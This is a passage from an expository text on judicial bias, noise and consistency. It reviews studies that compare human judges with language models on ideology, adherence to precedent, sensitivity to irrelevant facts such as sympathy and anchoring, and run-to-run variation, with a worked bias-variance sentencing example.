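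Trial judges show a similar pattern when they sentence. Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, linked more than 500,000 federal defendants to about 1,400 judges and compared judges within the same court, where cases are randomly assigned. Black defendants received longer sentences than similar non-Black defendants, and this gap was 3.0 months wider under Republican appointees than under Democratic appointees. Women received shorter sentences than similar men, and that gap was 2.0 months wider under Republican appointees. The judges' race, sex and experience as prosecutors did not fully explain these differences.

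Cohen and Yang also examined what happened after the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in January 2005. Until then, the guidelines had bound judges to a narrow range of sentences for each combination of offence and criminal record. In the next few years, the party difference in the racial gap doubled to 4.7 months, because Democratic appointees narrowed the gap in their own sentences while Republican appointees did not widen theirs. Since political differences between judges grew when the rules loosened, it makes sense to look for a model's lean first in cases that the rules leave open.

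The pattern also appears outside the United States. Epstein and colleagues describe research on Norway's Supreme Court, where justices appointed by social-democratic governments were more likely than others to vote for the public interest in economic cases. In Germany and France, the opposition's chance of overturning a law in the constitutional court varied with the party background of the judge with the deciding vote. Most of this research uses party as a stand-in for ideology, so it cannot separate a judge's convictions from her party loyalty.

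A difference of this kind does not always mean that one judge is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that every bail judge risks two errors, releasing someone who will commit a crime and jailing someone who would not. A conservative judge typically worries more about the first and a progressive judge more about the second, and evidence about the defendant cannot settle how to weigh them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that ideology can also distort how a judge reads the evidence or a precedent, which is harder to defend. The vote looks the same in both situations, so an ideal point does not show whether a judge weighed the errors differently or misread the evidence or precedent.

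### Language models on the justices' scale

Aldahoul and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models as to the justices. They collected 1,749 Supreme Court cases and gave 40 models a short description of each. They prompted each model, in wording that varied somewhat from case to case, to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge and answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". They combined the answers with the votes of the 16 justices who served during the period and estimated ideal points for models and justices together. They fixed the scale by placing Antonin Scalia on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side.

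Every model in the resulting chart is to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderately conservative justices. The chart shows 32 models; the researchers excluded those that answered "Neither" in more than half the cases. The models nearest the centre include GPT 5.4 Mini, Nemotron 3 120B and GLM 5 Turbo. Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini and two versions of Llama are further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the Court's liberals.

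Those four models are all small, and a court would be unlikely to buy any of them for drafting. It would be odd for the smallest models to have the strongest political lean, so their positions may partly reflect a habit in how they answer, such as usually picking Side A. A model with that habit would still get an ideal point, but the point would depend on which party the researchers had called Side A. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the answers stayed stable when they changed the order of the answer labels, but that is a different test from swapping which party is Side A.

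In a second comparison, however, Aldahoul and colleagues counted how often each model agreed with each justice, and most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates. This is partly because a model that gives the expected answer in a unanimous case agrees with both groups. They also measured how evenly each model split between the typical Democratic and the typical Republican vote. The median model scored 0.99, where the maximum, 1, means an exactly even split.

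The two findings are consistent because Roberts and Kennedy are both in the conservative half of the scale. A voter who sided with each group half the time, or who voted by coin toss, would also land to their left. The result is good evidence that none of the charted models votes like a conservative justice, but much weaker evidence that they vote like liberal ones.

Small differences in position on this scale mean little. Of the 1,749 cases, 305 have no recorded votes by individual justices, so only the models' answers count there. In the others, up to 40 models answered alongside at most nine justices, so the models strongly influence which cases the software treats as ideological. The chart also places Neil Gorsuch nearer the centre than Roberts, which few people who follow the Court would do.

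The same models looked far more partisan when Aldahoul and colleagues gave them 46 policy questions from a large 2022 survey of American voters. Every model scored on the Democratic side, and several were more liberal than the average self-identified strong Democrat. Two of these, GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 120B, were among the most central models on the justices' scale. A court that chose software by its score on a political questionnaire could therefore be badly misled about how the software handles cases.

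Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the models' votes on bills and court cases scatter because the political direction of these texts is rarely obvious. The direction of a survey question about abortion or gun control is plain. If they are right, legal language removes some of the cues that produce partisan answers. This would be only partly reassuring, because a judge also needs answers that follow the law, and agreement rates don't measure whether the models' answers do.

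### What post-training changes

Post-training, with its examples and ratings, may be one source of the liberal answers. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this by comparing three models with their versions from before post-training. They asked each version the policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 voter surveys, repeating each question five times with the answers in one order and five times in another. They dropped a fourth model because its earlier version always chose the first answer listed.

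| Model | Shift to the left after post-training, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4, so Qwen's shift is almost half the distance between them. Before post-training, the models were mostly near the political centre, although Llama already fell between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After post-training, all three were close to the strong Democrats.

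Before post-training, the models scored near the centre because they gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, as many voters do, and these averaged out. The individual answers were not moderate. They were also not random, because they stayed fairly stable when the order changed. Post-training made the answers more liberal and more consistent with one another.

This is strong evidence about these three models, because little else differs within each pair, but it is weaker evidence about a court's drafting tool. The models are several generations old, the questions came from voter surveys rather than cases, and nobody has shown that a leftward shift on gun control carries over to how a model interprets "material" in a rent statute. It does show that a vendor can substantially change a model's politics without changing its original training text.

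A smaller study points to the original training text instead. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about 32 Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Each question came from a survey of at least 1,500 members of the public. For example, 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers asked every model each question 30 times, in six wordings, and recorded how often it supported the Court.

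They then searched large collections of training text for documents about each case and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The clearest result came from two versions of OLMo, a model whose developer publishes its training text. Their answers correlated with the opinions in that text at 0.63 and 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the views of the public, Democrats or Republicans. But with only 32 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate resemblance to one party.

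Xu and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the opinions in their post-training data and found no significant link. This can still be consistent with the before-and-after comparison, because raters' preferences can affect a model's answers on subjects that the post-training data never mention. That effect would show up when a model is compared with its earlier version, but not when its answers are compared with the opinions in the post-training data. Most likely, both stages matter, with the pretraining text supplying the opinions a model can reproduce and post-training affecting which of them it usually gives.

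### From the Supreme Court to a housing court

These experiments differ from the work of a drafting tool because the models received only a short description, without briefs, evidence or precedents, and answered in a word or two. Aldahoul and colleagues tested five alternative wordings, and most models gave similar answers each time. When the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several models mostly refused to take sides. But these checks used the voter surveys, so they don't show how stable the answers about court cases are.

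Longer answers give a milder picture. In another part of their study, Aldahoul and colleagues took real political questions that people had put to ChatGPT and sent them to five newer models. Three other language models then classified the replies. Between 64% and 80% of each newer model's replies counted as neutral, and the rest were more often liberal than conservative for all five. The classifiers agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a model that must choose between two sides will show a lean that it might not show in a page of prose. A drafting tool does both, since the draft has to end with a result. (The paper also reports an experiment on whether models change voters' minds, which is a separate question from what the models themselves answer.)

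Another problem is that most of the 1,749 cases are old and widely discussed, so a model may have learned the outcomes during training and repeated them. Republican appointees held a majority on the Court for nearly all of this period and won most of the cases that split along party lines. A model that remembered the results would therefore look more conservative than one that decided the cases without remembering them, so memory is more likely to have hidden a liberal lean than to have created one. Criticism of those decisions in the training text could have the opposite effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by using cases decided after a model's training ended, as Stiglitz did when he tested his forecasts on a later term.

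An average position can also hide large differences between subjects. On the voter survey, Mistral Large gave liberal answers about healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones about policing. Across all the models, the liberal tilt was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. Most models fell between the two parties on gun control, immigration and taxes. Housing was not among the subjects. A court cannot infer how a tool treats tenants from its overall score or its score on another subject, so it has to test the tool on tenants' cases.

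Supreme Court cases are also unusual. In 2020 the Court decided about 70 cases, while the federal appeals courts decided about 50,000 and the federal trial courts about 420,000. The justices choose most of their own cases and often pick questions on which lower courts disagree. The 32 cases that Xu and colleagues used are even more unusual, since experts selected them for their importance and public interest. A model might show a political lean in a famous dispute about religion, because it was trained on thousands of opinions about it, but show none in a case about a defective notice.

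Sunstein and colleagues expected much the same of human judges, and Cohen's larger sample showed that the lean extended well into routine appeals. It is unknown whether this also holds for models. No published study appears to have placed language models on the same scale as trial or appeals judges. Aldahoul and colleagues' sample includes models from 2026, such as GPT 5.4 and GLM 5 Turbo, but developers have since released newer ones.

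Researchers could use Cohen's method to fill the gap. They could take recent appeals between an individual and an institution, give the model the same briefs that the judges read, and count how often it sides with the individual. Because cases were assigned at random, Democratic and Republican panels heard comparable ones, so individuals' success rates before each kind of panel would give a normal human range. If individuals won 10% of the time before one kind and 15% before the other, a model that favoured them in 12% of cases would be within that range, and one that favoured them in 30% would be far outside it. This range would not transfer directly to evictions, where state courts apply different law and most tenants have no lawyer. A housing court would need a range from its own judges' decisions, and could get one only if it assigned cases at random and recorded who had raised which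 defence.

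## Testing whether a model follows the law and ignores irrelevant facts

Records of past cases show how often a judge or a model sides with tenants, but not which part of the case file produced the result. A judge who rules for most tenants may be following a precedent that favours them, or may feel sorry for them. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by writing the file themselves and controlling what changes between versions.

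### Changing the law and the sympathy separately

For the eviction case, an experimenter could write two versions of the law. In one, a binding precedent treats any overstated sum as a material defect. In the other, the precedent excuses a small error. She could also make the tenant either a nurse who fell behind while caring for her father or a gambler who lost the rent money at a casino. Neither story affects whether the notice was valid. Combining the two versions of the law with the two tenants produces four otherwise identical files, and each judge receives one at random. This design is called a factorial experiment.

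The experimenter needs to vary both the precedent and the tenant's story to see whether the law, an irrelevant fact, or both affect the outcome. Varying the story alone is not enough, because a model that ordered eviction in all four files would show no sympathy for the tenant but would also be ignoring the law.

### The war-crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that required this proof, which supported reversing the conviction,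 and the others received one that did not, which supported upholding it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had gone on to help lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, who affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction far more often than the sympathetic defendant's. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. The experimenters later gave the same file to 91 students at elite US law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that the precedent influenced the students and the defendant's character did not.

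Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that affirmed the conviction. Some of these rates are calculated from the differences they report between groups.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
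| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges affirmed 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the unsympathetic one's, a gap of 37 points. (The original paper reported 45 points. Spamann and Klöhn later corrected the data because three judges had voted to reverse while giving reasons for affirming.) Almost all of the gap comes from the first row. The rates imply that only eight of the 31 judges reversed, and that six of those eight were among the ten who had a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him. If three of those six had affirmed, the gap would have been about 18 points.

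The judges affirmed more often when the precedent supported reversal (86%) than when it supported affirming (65%), which neither a formalist nor a realist would expect. The small sample may explain this result too.

GPT-4o responded to the precedent, affirming the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported it and 76% of the time when it did not. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a careful judge could also affirm against it. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o tends to affirm because appeal courts uphold most decisions and models learn from their rulings. In this experiment, GPT-4o was more formalist than the judges but followed the precedent less closely than the students did.

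The defendant's character had little effect on GPT-4o's decisions. The model affirmed six percentage points more often for the sympathetic defendant, a difference small enough to be chance. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% of the judges', and never mentioned policy.

Posner and Saran repeated the test with six other models, each at two randomness settings. Their figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model, reversed nearly every time the precedent supported reversal, so it had no general tendency to affirm. Llama 4 Scout treated the sympathetic defendant more leniently at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated him more harshly at one setting and no differently at the other.

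Posner and Saran suggest that some of these models reacted to the defendant because they received the full file. The trial judgment and precedents were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries, which may have left out the personal details. This explanation is doubtful, because they report that those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

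The experiment also cannot show which detail influenced the judges, because the two men differed in nationality, remorse and what they did after the war. Posner and Saran note that a judge could treat remorse as legally relevant, as a clue to what the man had intended, although no judge gave this as a reason.

### Prompting GPT-4o to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o respond more like the human judges by changing its instructions. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant changed its forecast much.

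Next, the researchers told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. In its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned the Croat defendant's reconciliation work but said it did not excuse his crimes. The instruction did not make GPT-4o favor the sympathetic defendant, but it removed the effect of precedent on its decisions. The average gap between GPT-4o's affirmance rates and the judges' fell from 21 percentage points to 18, only because the model had become as unresponsive to precedent as they were. A test that measured only similarity to human judges would have counted this as an improvement.

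Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their companions. In the story, five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would affirm the war-crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. When Posner and Saran told it to adopt each philosophy itself, it affirmed every time, following precedent even under the philosophies of the two judges it had predicted would reverse.

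GPT-4o treated the two defendants differently only when it was asked to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. It also followed the precedent more closely than before. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards human judging, but they describe the model as more likely to approve the sympathetic man's conviction, which is the reverse of what the judges did. The model's explanations never mentioned his character, so a judge reading one would have seen no sign that it had influenced the answer.

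Posner and Saran attribute these failures to models learning the "official story" of judging. Published opinions present each result as the product of rules and leave out whatever else influenced the judge, so a model trained on them learns to reason from rules too. In a companion paper, they add that developers may have trained the models to respect the law. They tested neither explanation. But their results show that an instruction about one value can alter how a model treats something else, so a court that edits a system prompt to make drafts more compassionate should check that the drafts still follow precedent.

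### The choice-of-law case

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary dispute than a war-crimes appeal, which few judges ever hear. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving. A court had already valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, while Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

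The experimenters varied three things, which made eight versions:

- The court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which uses the flexible "most significant relationship" test.
- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- The file made either the passenger or the driver more likeable, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

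Klerman and Spamann designated the state of the accident as the correct answer in Wyoming and the state where both people lived as the correct answer in South Dakota. Swapping the accident state and the home state reversed the correct answer, so a judge who always preferred Nebraska could not score well.

The judges chose the designated law in 32 of 61 cases (52%), barely above chance. Which person was more likeable had no detectable effect on their choices. Posner and Saran ran each version through GPT-5 25 times, this time with the complete file, and it chose the designated law in all 200 runs. It did so again when they told it that it was in an experiment.

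GPT-5 might have scored well because the published study was in its training data. When Posner and Saran asked it to identify the source of the materials, it could not, and more than once it wrongly attributed them to Cass Sunstein. This makes simple recall unlikely, although a model can learn from a text without being able to identify it.

| Who decided | Chose the designated law | Pattern in the other decisions |
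|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | More departures under the flexible test |
| GPT-4o | 90% | All under the flexible test, all avoiding the cap |
| o4-mini | 79% | Varied with the place of the accident |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | More under the flexible test, and tended to avoid the cap |
| 61 judges | 52% | Tended to avoid the cap |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Tended to avoid the cap |
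| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always chose the state where both people lived |

None of the models favoured the more likeable person. The newest ones did best, though developers have since replaced even those.

The last column matters as much as the scores. There are only two possible answers, each correct half the time, so a model that follows any fixed habit scores 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, whatever the law required, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

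GPT-4o chose the designated law 90% of the time, but all 21 of its departures came in South Dakota when the designated law was Kansas's. Each time it chose Nebraska law instead, which gave the passenger an extra $500,000, and a third of these decisions mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. If Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o as often as GPT-5, it departed in 21 of the 50 runs in which the flexible test pointed to the cap. The model therefore leaned towards full compensation, which the average over all eight versions mostly hid.

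The judges leaned in a similar direction, choosing Nebraska law 69% of the time although it was the designated answer for only 54% of them. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the experimenters' own summary, published by Lutzi (2023), reports some bias towards plaintiffs under both tests. With 61 judges, the lean could be due to chance, but it fits what judges have done elsewhere. Posner and Saran note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. A model trained on legal texts could have picked up the same objection to caps.

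### What counts as an error

The 52% figure mostly reflects South Dakota's flexible test, which 48 of the 61 judges received. Of those 48, 22 chose the designated law (46%), compared with ten of the 13 who received Wyoming's fixed rule (77%). Weighting the eight versions equally would give an overall rate of 61%.

This matters because South Dakota's test is the one that Posner and Saran think allows answers other than the designated one. Under that test, the judge must consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment adds that, for damages, the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the strongest connection. The South Dakota Supreme Court applied the law of the state where both parties lived in two rulings, but the driver's side could argue that those cases were different.

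Even if either state was permissible, some judges made mistakes. The driver moved to South Dakota after the accident, but the test depends on where people lived when it happened. Posner and Saran read the explanations of the 26 judges who departed from the designated answer in South Dakota and found that 14 had relied on the later move. If the other 12 decisions were all permissible, the judges' overall score would rise to 72%. The gap between them and GPT-5 would shrink from 48 points to 28, which is still large.

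In Wyoming, two of the three judges who departed from the rule used a public policy exception to avoid the cap. Klerman and Spamann count both decisions as errors. A realist might defend them, and an appeal court might accept or reject the exception.

GPT-5's perfect score also means different things under the two tests. In Wyoming the rule leaves little room for choice, so 100 correct answers out of 100 are good evidence that the model applied it. In all 100 South Dakota runs, the model chose the state where both people lived. If South Dakota's test permits either state, this shows a uniform preference for one permissible answer. The preference is sensible and supported by two state supreme court rulings, but a judge who saw only the model's drafts would not learn that she had a choice. The experiment would have been more useful to a court if each model had also been asked how strong the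 case for the other state was.

Posner made a similar point in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026). When a case could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". GPT-5's uniform answers give the parties much less to argue about, because they don't show that the case could have been decided differently.

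### How closely the experimental file resembles a real one

Both experiments used unusually simple cases, in which the two sides had competent briefs of similar quality, the facts were no longer in dispute, and one legal question decided the outcome. In housing court, the landlord often has a lawyer while the tenant submits only a handwritten note. Suttle's experiment with stronger and weaker advocates suggests that this imbalance could affect a model even if the model ignored every personal detail about the tenant. The two experiments with balanced briefs did not test for this effect.

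Posner and Saran had good reasons for using an artificial case. Real rulings may be in a model's training data, most real disputes settle without a published decision, and nobody can say for certain which result was correct. An experiment avoids these problems and shows which features of a case file affect the model's answer. It doesn't show how often those features occur in a court's daily work, or how a model performs when the parties dispute the facts.

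The conditions were artificial for the judges too. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, discusses the GPT-4o study in *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) and describes how she normally decides cases. She reads the briefs, does her own research and talks to her clerks, and she is often surprised to rule the opposite way from what she expected before the hearing. The judges in the experiments had less than an hour and no clerks, hearing or colleagues. With more time, some would probably have noticed when the driver moved. The 52% figure may therefore understate how well federal judges apply the law in real cases.

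Norton also describes options that a vote between two outcomes cannot record. If binding law requires a result she dislikes, she will follow it ("hold my nose and do it"), but she may add a footnote urging the appeal court to reconsider. She may also warn the lawyers that they could lose and suggest that they settle. She would count as a strict formalist by the experimenters' measure, even though she tries to soften or change the rule by other means.

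Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges as subjects are likely to reveal how judges behave in court. For software, the same reasoning favours testing the product that the court would actually use. Posner and Saran used general-purpose models with a two-sentence system prompt. A commercial drafting tool may add retrieval, a long system prompt and templates, any of which could change the result. GPT-5's score is encouraging for the model itself but provides little evidence of how a vendor's tool built around it would perform.

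### Victims, prestige and dice

Other researchers have found that some irrelevant details do affect models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on short scenarios, changing one detail at a time, and compared the results with earlier studies of people. Two were versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), and the others were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

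The first story tests whether people or models think better of someone merely because she was harmed. A student lends her iPad to a classmate, who in one version breaks it. The student acts the same way in both versions, so her moral character should get the same rating. The other stories test whether prestige affects judgments about an employer accused of discrimination, a person who steals from patients, and an expert witness in a death penalty case.

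| Change in the story | Effect on people | Smallest and largest effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks the student's iPad | Moral rating rises 0.5 points out of 9 | +0.5 (DeepSeek) to +1.9 (Gemini) |
| The employer is prestigious | Compensation is 3 times as high | 1.6 times (ChatGPT Thinking) to 3 times (Gemini) |
| The thief is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | 3 months shorter (Gemini) to 13 months longer (DeepSeek) |
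| The expert is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rises 1.5 points out of 10 | +0.1 (Gemini) to +0.6 (ChatGPT Thinking) |

The models were at least as generous to the victim as people were, but the expert's university influenced them much less. No model was best or worst throughout. Gemini was influenced most by the broken iPad and least by the expert's university. Claude did not give usable answers to the last two stories, so those rows cover the other four models.

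The figures from this small study are rough, because Liu used ten answers for each version of a story and the amounts varied widely. Gemini's awards against the employers ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so one or two extreme answers could account for much of its threefold difference. The human figures come from several studies with different stories. One of those studies compared real lawsuits, in which prestigious employers may have differed from others in ways besides their reputation.

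Also, some of these details may be relevant. Many courts give longer sentences for abuse of trust, and a doctor who steals from patients may have abused more trust than a receptionist. A court might also think a large company needs a larger penalty to deter it. The expert's university is a clearer example of an irrelevant detail, since the testimony was the same in both versions.

Liu also tested for a bias against some victims of sexual assault. In an earlier study, people rated a victim's character 0.9 points lower if she had consented to intimacy and then withdrawn consent. Liu reports that no model showed this bias. But only the two versions of ChatGPT answered both forms of the question, and both gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time. A difference may not show when scores are at the top of the scale, so this is weak evidence that the models lack the bias.

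A number can influence a sentence even when it has nothing to do with the crime. This effect, called anchoring, is what Rodriguez feared from an AI tool's first answer. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich and colleagues showed experienced legal professionals sentencing demands that came from an irrelevant source or that the participants knew were random. In one experiment, the participants threw dice to get the number. Those who threw a total of 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who threw 9 gave 7.81 months. Experience did not reduce the effect. Another experiment suggested that anchoring happens because people think of arguments against the defendant more readily after seeing a high number.

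Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the dice test for Jev, a model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of written text. They gave Jev one line stating the total of two dice, followed by a description of a shoplifting case. Jev then rated the right sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. They collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12. Raising the total from 3 to 9 increased the average sentence from 6.25 to 6.55 months, about nine days. The same change added about eleven weeks to the human sentences.

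The effect on Jev is too large to be chance, given the number of responses, but it is only about an eighth as large as the effect on people. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Jev spread its probability widely across the scale of possible sentences, which kept its average near the six-month midpoint whatever the dice showed. The legal professionals had also thrown the dice themselves, which probably made the number harder to ignore than one stated in a prompt.

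Imperatrice and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they reworded a familiar puzzle. The puzzle asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the well-known version correctly in all 500 responses and a reworded version wrongly in all 500, with high confidence each time. A model that does well on a published experiment may therefore fail on a new case that raises the same issue. Posner and Saran checked that GPT-5 could not name the source of their experiment, but this doesn't rule out the problem. Repeating their test with a newly written dispute would be more convincing.

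Another of the Jev experiments may explain why likeable defendants had so little effect on GPT-4o and GPT-5 while prestige affected Liu's models. Imperatrice and colleagues had Jev choose between a safe option and a risky one, with the same outcomes described either as gains or as losses. Describing them as losses raised the average probability Jev assigned to the risky option by 34 percentage points, but this rarely changed its choice. It chose the safe option 97% of the time, compared with 100% when the outcomes were described as gains.

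Posner and Saran asked for one of two verdicts, which could hide a shift of this kind. Liu mostly asked for amounts and ratings, which reveal smaller changes. In an eviction case, a judge decides who wins and may also decide how long the tenant has to pay or move out. A housing court that tested only a tool's verdicts could miss that the tool gives likeable tenants an extra month.

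## Measuring consistency between judges and between runs of a model

A model that follows precedent and ignores irrelevant facts, such as a tenant's gambling, can still recommend eviction in one run and dismissal in the next on the same file. Judges also differ from one another, and the same judge can decide differently on different days. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. Many people hope software will reduce it, so a court needs to know how noisy its judges are now and how noisy the tool is.

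### How much depends on the judge

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges on whether to grant asylum, which lets people who fear persecution at home stay in the country. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

This comparison is informative only if the two judges received similar cases. When a court assigns cases by lottery, each judge gets, on average, the same mix of strong and weak claims, including features that no database records, such as signs of remorse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish such information, which only the judge can see, from noise such as the effect of fatigue. Under a lottery, two judges' caseloads differ only by chance. A judge who grants half of all claims in the long run will grant between 40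 and 60 of any 100 about 95% of the time, so chance cannot explain rates of 5% and 88%.

*Refugee Roulette* also reports that applicants with lawyers won 46% of their cases and those without won 16%. Lawyers are not assigned at random and may prefer promising cases, so this gap does not measure how much a lawyer helps.

Immigration courts do not assign every case at random either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, therefore adjusted for recorded differences between cases in a 2016 report. A typical applicant's chance of asylum still varied between judges by 47 percentage points if she had applied on her own initiative, and by 57 points if she had applied only after the government began trying to deport her.

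James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared the average sentences given by federal judges who were assigned cases at random. Just before the federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, two typical judges differed by 17%, or 4.9 months. In the years after, they differed by 11%, or 3.9 months.

Judges can disagree about individual cases even when their average rates match. Suppose Judge Adams and Judge Brown each dismiss half of their eviction claims, but Adams dismisses those where the notice states the wrong sum and Brown dismisses those where the notice was late. Many tenants would win before one judge and lose before the other. Researchers can detect this disagreement only by giving many judges the same file.

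In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was seven years. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein calculated that two of these judges, picked at random, would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same defendant. About half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher overall. The rest arose mostly because judges disagreed about which defendants deserved longer sentences. The judges worked from short descriptions and had no sentencing guidelines, so 3.8 years is not an estimate for a court today. But studies of randomly assigned cases mainly detect differences in overall harshness, so their estimates, such as 3.9 months, understate how much a defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

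### Parole rulings before and after meals

The most famous study of inconsistency in a judge's rulings within a single day is also the most disputed. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero, then returned to about 65% after a meal break.

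Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. The parole boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and usually left those without lawyers until last. Prisoners without lawyers won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for the others, so success rates would fall before each break even if hunger had no effect. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Andreas Glöckner later pointed out that favourable rulings took longer. If judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases in a session will mostly be refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce at least part of the drop.

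The study therefore does not establish that hunger makes judges refuse parole, and it is a poor reason to prefer a machine. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites it together with its critics and with a better-designed study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Courts cannot schedule hearings around an unexpected loss, so the cases heard in those weeks should resemble the cases heard in other weeks.

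### Bias and noise in months of prison

In statistics, bias is the average difference between a set of decisions and the right answer. A lean is a kind of bias, if the question has a right answer. A tool can reduce noise and add bias at the same time, so a court needs a way to count both. The usual formula is:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between each sentence and the right one. It equals the square of the bias, which is the difference between the average sentence and the right one, plus the variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the sentences spread around their own average. The formula holds because each sentence's error is the bias plus that sentence's signed distance from the average. These distances sum to zero, so when the errors are squared and averaged, the terms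 that multiply the bias by a distance cancel out and only the two squared terms remain.

Suppose the right sentence for a certain burglary is 24 months. Two identical defendants go before two judges, and another two receive the sentence a model recommends.

| | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 16 and 36 months | 30 and 34 months |
| Average sentence | 26 months | 32 months |
| Bias | 2 | 8 |
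| Standard deviation | 10 | 2 |
| Mean squared error | 4 + 100 = 104 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Average time served beyond 24 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The model scores better, but it adds eight months to the average sentence, six more than the judges add. Across 1,000 defendants, that difference adds up to 500 extra years in prison.

Squaring the errors is a value judgement. It counts one error of 12 months as heavily as four errors of six months, and it treats a sentence that is too short as just as bad as one that is too long. Someone who cares mainly about people spending too long in prison would look at the last row, where the judges do better.

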